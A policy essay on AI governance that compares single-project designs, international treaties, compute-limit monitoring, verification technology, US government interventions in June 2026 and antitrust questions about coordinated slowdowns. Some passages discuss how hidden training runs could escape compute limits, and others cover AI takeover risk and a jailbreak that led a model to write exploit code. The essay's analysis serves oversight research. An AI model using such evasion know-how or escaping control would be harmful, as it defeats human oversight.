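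The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI must follow or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The nine founders, including the United States, would together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, each founding country's leader would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

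These physical controls are a better answer than voting rules to Forethought's question about what would restrain a powerful project. They might still fail, because American soldiers could surround the half of the data centers on American soil, and engineers who built the switches might know how to disable them.

The design would also speed up AI at first. The project would use three to ten times as much compute as the largest training run that would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. Forethought says this would be a good trade. That would not hold if the project got a large lead and then declined to slow down, and the US government, which would have a majority on ordinary questions, might well be tempted to do this. Forethought has set this research aside, so nobody there is now developing a fuller answer.

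### Shared ownership without a government project

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model that would spread power without asking governments to build anything. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, charities and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign rivals could own large stakes, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country, which would give them less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them.

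Running the project as a regulated company is attractive mainly because it relies on familiar institutions. Courts and investors already know how to protect shareholders, whereas a new treaty organization could take many years to set up. This arrangement would also divide power between the company's owners and the government that regulates it. If governments wanted stronger protection, several countries could hold digital keys to the data centers, and the machines would shut down if too many countries withheld approval.

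Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the US. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has an equal share, to almost 1, if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership and about 0.96 for a project that all Americans controlled equally.

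Both figures represent extreme inequality, and the difference between them is little help in judging who could stop a dangerous decision. Americans without shares would lose the influence they would have had as voters. Unequal voting rights could concentrate control further. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that some shares might carry 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 percent of a company's shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. He would ideally spread voting rights widely, but existing founders would have to agree.

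Bostrom's model doesn't settle whether there should be one developer, because he designed it to work with one or several. In the single-company version, the government would favor one company over its competitors by subsidizing it, waiving antitrust law so that it could acquire them, or licensing no one else. The version with several companies would look much more like today's industry. Bostrom thinks the choice depends on whether AGI is basically another useful technology, in which case competition is good, or a unique danger that requires a single developer with the ability to stop.

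Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and said in 2025 that he was not proposing it with great conviction. Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, which brought the industry closer to it. The industry still lacks the model's most distinctive part, which is inviting Chinese investors to own a share, because the United States is trying to keep advanced AI from China.

### One authority over several builders

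Several proposals try to get the benefits of a single project without giving one organization the only powerful AI. Forethought suggested two in a 2024 note. In the first, a central project would only pretrain and safety-test models, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would refine and sell them. In the second, several companies could keep building AI, but would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable systems.

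*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty based on the second idea. Companies could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, an international network of AI safety institutes would audit each company's models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

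If several companies build frontier AI, experts at one could expose misconduct at another, and customers would have a choice. The companies would still race, because each would want to be the first to get approval. The central body could reduce this incentive by letting them all move to the next level at the same time, though the company that had prepared fastest would still have an advantage.

Forethought's Intelsat design would also allow some large training runs outside the project. Under its draft treaty, member countries could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP themselves if the project approved and inspectors checked that the AI would not be able to automate much AI research. Grok 4 used about half that much compute. If the treaty had been in force in mid-2026, no known training run would have needed approval, whereas MAGIC's limit, which is a thousand times lower, would have stopped all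 frontier development outside the consortium.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes sorting AI by risk. Companies could build higher-risk systems under license, only an international laboratory could build very high-risk ones, and nobody could build those that endangered humanity until adequate safeguards existed. It is hard to categorize a model before training because developers can't predict exactly what it will be able to do. A licensed company might therefore discover only after building a model that it should have been left to the international laboratory.

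*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* comes closest to combining a single project with MAIM. It proposes an international organization that would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Member states could use collective off-switches if the organization abused its power, and in extreme cases could intervene alone. This protects against a takeover by the project's own leaders better than a board of directors would. But any member government could also threaten to shut down the world's main AI project to gain leverage in a trade dispute.

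## Whether monitoring can work without centralization

A single project appeals to people partly because inspectors would have only one developer to watch. If inspectors could reliably hold many developers to the same limits, governments would not need to merge the projects. Otherwise, governments can halt them all, allow only one, or accept the risk. Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

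In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, but less so than about international limits. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) A national regulator can demand evidence of safety from competing companies and keep their secrets, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Internationally, he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less sure it could stay confident for decades, mainly because algorithms keep improving.

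### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. Once the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold, a developer could reach the capability without breaking the limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years, which is about 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year and about 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold.

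The threefold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold estimate is the upper figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The paper takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how much the compute needed fell each year. Across a dozen scores, the estimates range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, with a weighted average of 57 and a median of 16. The paper forecasts a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

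The two estimates also measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly followers match a level that a leader has already reached. Followers know that it can be done, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Their catch-up speed is the right measure for the example above, but a hidden project trying to go beyond today's frontier would have nobody to follow and would probably advance more slowly.

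A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to running the model. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to reach a particular DeepSeek model's score would fall about 12.7-fold in one year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newer review of the evidence, puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy, so each trend line depends on a handful of models. The review also describes experiments on individual algorithms that imply a much slower rate, 2.23-fold a year, for training runs of 10²³ FLOP, though the researchers had to extrapolate from runs at least 100,000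 times smaller.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on individual algorithms | 2.23-fold | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Some gains in algorithmic efficiency are larger when developers use more compute. In the experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could train only small models would benefit less from such an improvement, so a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But Epoch AI's author thinks much of the trend comes from better data, including data written by stronger models. An early model trained on such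 data kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. Developers could still use this method during a halt that left today's best models in public use.

Carlsmith suggests that governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² after two years, which sixteen H100s could reach in a week. A year later it would have to be 10²¹, which a single H100 could reach in about 11 days. Inspectors could not find every H100, so lowering the limit would keep monitoring effective for a few more years at most unless research also slowed down.

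Carlsmith calculates that if the leader paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He uses the older rate of roughly threefold a year. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, they would catch up in one and two years, respectively. He expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up again. His estimate of "at least a few years" is plausible if the pause slows research but otherwise optimistic.

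### What a training limit can miss

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Spreading the work over many smaller sites is harder but possible, and inspectors who looked only for huge sites would miss it. In 2026 MIRI published one project on detecting such training during a pause and another on interconnect limits, which make chips of little use for training by restricting how fast they can exchange data.

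A training limit also doesn't restrict how long a finished model may work on a problem. Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine training thresholds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a MIRI fellowship, finds that it weakens the thresholds but doesn't make them useless. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (small pieces of text) to match what models with ten times as much training achieved with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the post puts the figure at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The gains from using more tokens eventually level off, and models with more training do better with the same number of tokens.

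Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about models that write training data for their successors. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, so such data is becoming cheap to produce. Outsiders can't tell from public figures how much labs rely on it. Inspectors would therefore need to check how developers run their models as well as how they train them.

To account for chips already sold, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes adding up the main chipmakers' production and sales, subtracting the chips that known projects declare, and searching for the rest with satellite images and electricity data. Even if auditors could account for 99 percent of 10 million H100s, the missing 100,000 could still train a model the size of Grok 4 in about two months. Most of those chips might be broken or scattered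 among small owners, but the auditors wouldn't know.

### Inspectors inside the labs

AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need new technology to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's labs, with physical access and permission to read messages, code and computing logs. They could question staff and use AI to search the records. This would let them see things that counting chips can't reveal, such as whether AI models were designing their successors. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, suggested these inspections.

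The essay compares this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Unlike counting warheads, though, reading a lab's code teaches inspectors how to build better AI. The essay replies that such secrets already leak through published research, spies, and staff who change jobs. That is partly true, but the leading country would still lose more than its rival under an agreement that gave inspectors full access. Such an agreement could also help hidden projects, because any algorithm an inspector took home would let those projects do more with their chips.

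### What engineers have built so far

Another approach is to show inspectors as little as possible. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centers:

1. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves groups of AI chips. Inspectors receive only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, and the owner keeps the record itself.
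2. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random.
3. The owner feeds the matching records into a sealed set of computers on the site, some of them supplied by each side and some by a third party.
4. These computers separately rerun the work. They release only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the work followed the rules.

Parts of this exist, but nobody has yet put them together and attacked the result.

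| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Commercial devices, including 60 at Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt | A version that two hostile governments would trust |
| Rerunning AI work exactly | A proof of concept with a small model | A faster version |
| Sealed computers | Systems that check nuclear warheads and give inspectors only a yes or no | An equivalent for AI |
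| Mathematical proofs, which could replace the sealed computers | A proof for one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, which took 803 seconds on one chip | Lower costs and a way to reproduce AI chips' rounding errors |

Random sampling works here as it does in Shavit's scheme. With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who breaks the rules in one record in a thousand. But hardware faults can look like cheating. If the system wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, as many as the cheater's violations would. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, about one audit in 33 will produce a false alarm. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms, because otherwise a cheater could blame every alarm on a malfunction.

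More money could speed up this engineering. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers faster development of verification technology, among other areas. It recommends measures chosen to have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research proves unlikely.

### How sure rivals need to be

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs enforceable limits more than trust.

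An example from Carlsmith helps show how much assurance is enough. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 20, a shared world at 60, and extinction at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
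|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 54 | 8 |
| Country races | 50 | 29 |

The country should hold back if it is at least 84 percent sure that its rival will do the same. If it minded its rival's victory less, valuing that world at 50 and a shared one at 75, 46 percent would be enough. Verification can be imperfect, but it has to be better when the two governments fear each other more. It won't help with a government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk, because that government may race whatever its rival does. Researchers in the two countries are working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could let China and the United States cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders.

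Checking that everyone has stopped is easier than deciding who may continue. Carlsmith notes that an international body could approve a new model only after seeing how the developer planned to make it safe, which might reveal the developer's most valuable methods. The United States would assume that some of the body's staff would pass these on to China. The countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms and the developers would have much less to compete over. Monitoring could therefore push countries toward a joint project even if nobody planned one. Better ways of checking a model confidentially would reduce that pressure.

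### A single project would need monitoring too

Merging the developers would simplify part of the inspectors' work. They would have one frontier developer to watch, and any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, so they wouldn't have to judge whether it was safe. But they would still have to find it. Better algorithms would weaken the compute limit that MAGIC, the proposed international consortium, would set for outsiders, just as they would weaken MIRI's. Inspectors would also still have to check that ordinary companies running finished models in large data centers weren't training new ones.

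Unlike the parties to a halt, a single project could stay ahead of hidden competitors by continuing to improve its own models. That lead would help prevent a rival from dominating the world, but it would help much less against AI escaping human control, because an outsider could cause that disaster without overtaking anyone. The project would also lose its lead whenever it paused to fix a problem, although the ability to pause is the main argument for having a single project. Any methods that leaked from it would help outsiders catch up faster.

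A national project would solve even less, since China's developers would remain outside it. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety plan assumes that the United States has centralized development, but Hastings-Woodhouse still wants the project to develop ways of verifying international agreements. If nobody can detect hidden training, a single project's monopoly is as hard to enforce as a halt, and governments must accept some of the risk with either.

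### What a trial would have to show

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets a broad goal, which is to confirm claims about how developers train, test and use models without exposing their secrets. A convincing trial would have to include people who were trying to defeat the system:

- **Cheating.** A team with the data center owner's full help attempts a forbidden training run, and inspectors catch it before it finishes.
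- **Honest use.** The data center does its normal work for several months with few false alarms.
- **Secrecy.** A second team plays hostile inspectors and fails to steal the owner's models or methods.
- **Hardware.** The system works on both American and Chinese chips that are already in use, and each side can check the equipment it relies on.
- **Hidden sites.** One agency conceals clusters of different sizes, and another looks for them using only what a foreign government would know.

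The United States could start most of these tests in a single data center without waiting for a treaty. Searching for hidden sites would be harder to stage, but it would give negotiators a better idea of how long a limit could last. Suppose the searchers reliably found clusters of 1,000 H100s but nothing smaller. A hidden cluster just below that size could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. It could produce the capability in the first example once the compute needed had fallen a little more than threefold, which would take about a year at the slowest widely cited rate and six months at Epoch AI's. If the searchers could find clusters as small as 100 H100s, those times would grow to about three years and 18 months.

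## Whether monitoring itself concentrates control

Even if inspectors passed all of those trials, someone would still have to decide how to act on their findings. Compute monitoring leaves many companies in business, but the government that inspects them could come to decide which of them may release a model or train the next one. People who oppose a single AI project because it would concentrate power therefore have reason to worry about monitoring too. A real case arose in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

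### From information to a veto

Oversight usually starts with information. If officials know that a dangerous model is coming, voters will blame them for allowing its release, so they ask the company to wait. A company that wants government contracts will probably agree. After a few such requests, everyone expects the company to get permission, even if no law requires it.

| Stage | What officials can do | What could keep them from going further |
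|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Learn who is training large models | A ban on sharing reports with agencies that award contracts or punish companies |
| Early access | Test a model before release and ask for changes | A deadline after which the company may release the model |
| Approval | Block a release or a training run | Published criteria and quick review by a judge |
| Selection | Choose which companies may build AI and who may buy it | The same rules for every company, which only Congress can change |

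Sastry and colleagues proposed legal safeguards such as judicial review, but these work mainly at the approval stage. By then a company may already have given in to several informal requests that no judge saw. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that even a well-meant regulatory choke point would become a political tool for a later administration. MIRI concedes a similar risk in its own plan.

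### The United States in June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under one clause, nothing in the section that set out this process authorized mandatory licensing.

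Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, by J. Benton Heath, points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners' early access may last. A model could therefore remain available only to the government and a few favored companies indefinitely. Others thought the order was too weak. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praised the government test as the basis for a workable mandatory system, but the order ruled out such a system.

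Ten days later the government showed that it could block a model anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organizations. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

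The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models could write the same code, including two from OpenAI and one from China. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

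The government also intervened in an OpenAI release during those weeks. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, and at the government's request it released the model on June 26 to only around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to The Information. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

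In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps add up to licensing although no single one does. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote in the legal journal Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Critics on the right agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

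### Monitoring or executive discretion?

The Fable case is little evidence about compute monitoring. Officials learned of the jailbreak because of Amazon's research, not because of a chip registry or a report on a training run. Their power to act came from export control law, which predated the June order. The order's licensing clause offered no protection because it limited only what its own section authorized, and under another clause the order created no rights anyone could enforce against the government in court. If Congress had banned compute monitoring in May, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter in June.

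GPT-5.6 is better evidence that information can lead to control. The government moved from early access to approval when it asked OpenAI to limit a model that officials already knew well from the previews. Anthropic's experience must have made the request harder to refuse. But fear may not be the whole explanation, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Companies have since made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord, and after June they might well wonder what would have happened if they had refused.

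The unequal treatment was possible because officials had discretion. If eight other models could write the same code, a rule based on that ability would have covered them too. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, but the government published no criteria for checking it. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it's hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, but he objects that secret rules could let an administration give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

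If Altman's memo was accurate, officials did part of what the last row of the table describes when they approved GPT-5.6's customers one at a time. They did not choose who could build AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI could both keep training, and the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 lasted 19 and 12 days. Still, a 19-day delay would use up about a fifth of a three-month lead. A company also needs sales to pay for its next training run, so a government that could block releases for long enough would eventually decide who builds. Forethought feared that a single project would become entangled with the president, but the events of June showed that a president can already control several private companies to a surprising degree.

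How easily officials can abuse monitoring depends on what they measure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls compute a screen rather than a definition of risk, since it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A secret test of a model's capabilities might be much more accurate, but a company would have to take the government's word for the result. With a published compute threshold, the company can check its own training run. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to examine and then publish the standard for blocking one.

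Anthropic has more reason than any other company to resent a government veto, but it still wants the government to have one. In its statement on the directive, it asked for a process that was set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner similarly suggests that Congress might give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Judicial review alone would have been too slow in June, since few lawsuits end within 19 days. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, by requiring censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected, so that the filmmaker did not have to sue first. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle,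 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Congress could, for example, make every block expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

Opponents of licensing reply that a statute would make the choke point permanent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warns that even a voluntary review could favor established companies and give future administrations leverage. That danger is real, but informal arrangements have not avoided it. The James Madison Institute preferred voluntary testing without new legal powers, which is roughly what existed on June 11. A narrow statute would at least give courts something to enforce, though it would do much less against a government willing to ignore them.

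The veto also has a large gap. The framework doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials can delay an American company's closed model while a Chinese developer publishes an open model that officials have no practical way to recall.

### Letting the labs set the pace together

The companies could instead agree on a speed among themselves. That would give the government less control, but it might violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. *Senators sought to add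 AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had already secured a narrower exemption in the annual defense bill earlier that year.

The labs want legal protection because each is afraid to stop alone and may be breaking the law if it stops by agreement. The legal scholar Felstead (2025) made a version of this argument before the companies did, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He was mainly concerned with joint testing and shared safety information, and thought that even the possibility of an investigation could deter companies. In March, he suggested in Lawfare that Congress create safe harbors, perhaps modeled on an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. He returned to the question after Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers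 verifiably did the same (Lawfare). Only a promise that depends on what competitors do, as Anthropic's does, needs legal protection.

A company can slow down by itself without an exemption, so OpenAI does not need to wait for Congress before taking a first step. Altman has promised that OpenAI will slow down by itself, and Anthropic has already delayed its next model. It is less certain how far either company would go without a promise from the other.

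Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They want the companies to hold structured safety talks until there is real leadership in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are consistent, because a company that expects Congress to take two years to pass a law could reasonably want permission to coordinate until then.

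The better objection is that an exemption could protect a cartel. Suppose two companies charge $10 for a task and each is about to release a model that does it for $5. If they agree to wait 60 days, citing safety, their customers pay double for two months. An agreement to wait before using new models for AI research, like the speed limit Amodei proposes, is harder to abuse this way because customers could still buy the new model at once. An exemption could cover that kind of wait and exclude agreements about prices, customers and release dates.

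Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One thought an organization that sets industry standards could handle safety within existing law. Hanley and Rao's approach also avoids an exemption and relies instead on talks, which could produce shared tests and a common way of reporting incidents. Each company would then decide for itself whether to slow down.

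But guidance may not be enough for a binding slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Even with a letter from the Justice Department, a customer or a state could still sue them.

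A law that set the pace of AI development for every company would avoid the problem, because companies that separately obey a law have not conspired. It would also leave the decision with people voters can remove. An exemption is therefore most useful as a stopgap, and Congress could give it an expiry date and let any developer join on the same terms. If officials could grant or withdraw it company by company, the administration would have another way to favor particular companies.

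### Making society harder to hurt

Some people would rather not trust governments or companies with this much control. They want AI to be widely available and society to become better at withstanding its misuse.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, argued in a 2025 essay against relying on nonproliferation to prevent misuse. Her reason is that as a dangerous capability gets cheaper, governments have to control more people to stop it from spreading. She would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when almost anyone can have it. During that time, software companies could fix flaws that AI had found, and firms that make DNA to order could get better at spotting dangerous requests.

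The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggest how long a buffer might be. Sixteen H100s running for a year provide about a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cluster of that size could match Grok 4 after a little over six years of progress, or after three years if it falls tenfold a year. The buffer disappears almost entirely if someone steals a model or publishes its weights.

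Toner's approach still needs some monitoring, since nobody can prepare for a capability without knowing it exists. Baker and colleagues gave nearly the same purpose for verification. Toner objects more to trying to control the spread of AI indefinitely than to monitoring frontier AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He distrusts plans that put a small group in charge of AI, but in early 2025 he also described a last resort in which large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Each signature would apply to every chip, so nobody could use the system to shut down one disfavored company, as officials could in June. For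 the same reason, it couldn't single out a reckless developer, and shutting down every chip would be so disruptive that the system might go unused in a real emergency.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that officials who owned or directed AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survived. He extends this objection to partial measures, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies. He prefers competition and rules that apply to everyone. His essay is mainly about ownership and central direction, so it is a stronger case against a national project than against inspections.

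Toner belongs to the AI safety community. Buterin is on its edge; he donates to MIRI and other safety groups but has his own program. Thierer is outside it and argues mostly on grounds of innovation and freedom. Quoting all three as safety experts opposed to monitoring would misstate Thierer's field and what Toner and Buterin oppose.

Resilience also involves choosing who gets which tools. The June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Giving defenders a new model before attackers have it is a sensible use of the buffer, but whoever decides who counts as a defender holds the same power over "trusted partners" that worries Heath and Conner.

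The main reply to all three is that society cannot recover from some harms. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack and fix the flaw that let the attackers in. Society could not recover that way from an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, or from AI systems taking control of the means of stopping them. Suppose defenses stop 99 percent of attempts. With 100 attempts a year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Society can tolerate that risk if the harm is fraud, but not if it is such a pandemic. Wide access to capable AI would probably also increase the number of attempts.

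Better defenses are worth having regardless, because controls do not reach every model. A Chinese model that the directive did not cover could write the same exploit as Fable. Whether better defenses are enough depends on the first serious failure. If it is survivable, people can learn from it, and Toner's buffer gives them time to act on what they learn. The swarm that Amodei fears could take over the internet might leave no such time, and preventing it would require someone with the power to stop a developer from running a model.

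## How much of the safety community supports centralization

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers whether a single organization should build frontier AI. The available evidence comes from open letters, organizations' published plans, and surveys on other questions. It suggests that only a minority of the community supports a single project, but it doesn't support a reliable percentage.

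### Surveys on related questions

The closest recent survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February the organizers asked attendees how large the risks were and how the field should divide its resources. They published answers from the 59 people who agreed to share them but did not report a response rate. The median respondent estimated a 25 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

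Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't show whether respondents would oppose a single project, because they weren't asked which remedy they preferred, and Forethought has cited the danger of concentrated power both against a project close to the US government and in favor of an international one.

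The sample was also narrow. A researcher who commented on the results guessed that the kind of people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety. He added that widely read memos at the summit had emphasized the danger of human takeover. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

An informal online poll addressed the question a little more directly. Its 39 voters were interested in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff. Only two voted for speeding up AI in a safe American laboratory. Ten wanted an immediate pause, eight wanted one if AI crossed some threshold, and five wanted nobody ever to build AGI. The laboratory option didn't specify what would happen to other developers, and 39 volunteers can't represent the whole field.

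Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Either group could include supporters of a single project, because a country might centralize development to get a valuable technology first or to slow down a dangerous one.

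Older studies asked what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements, and 51 replied. The respondents overwhelmingly supported outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. Every statement was about what AGI labs should do, so someone who wanted only one lab could have agreed with all 50.

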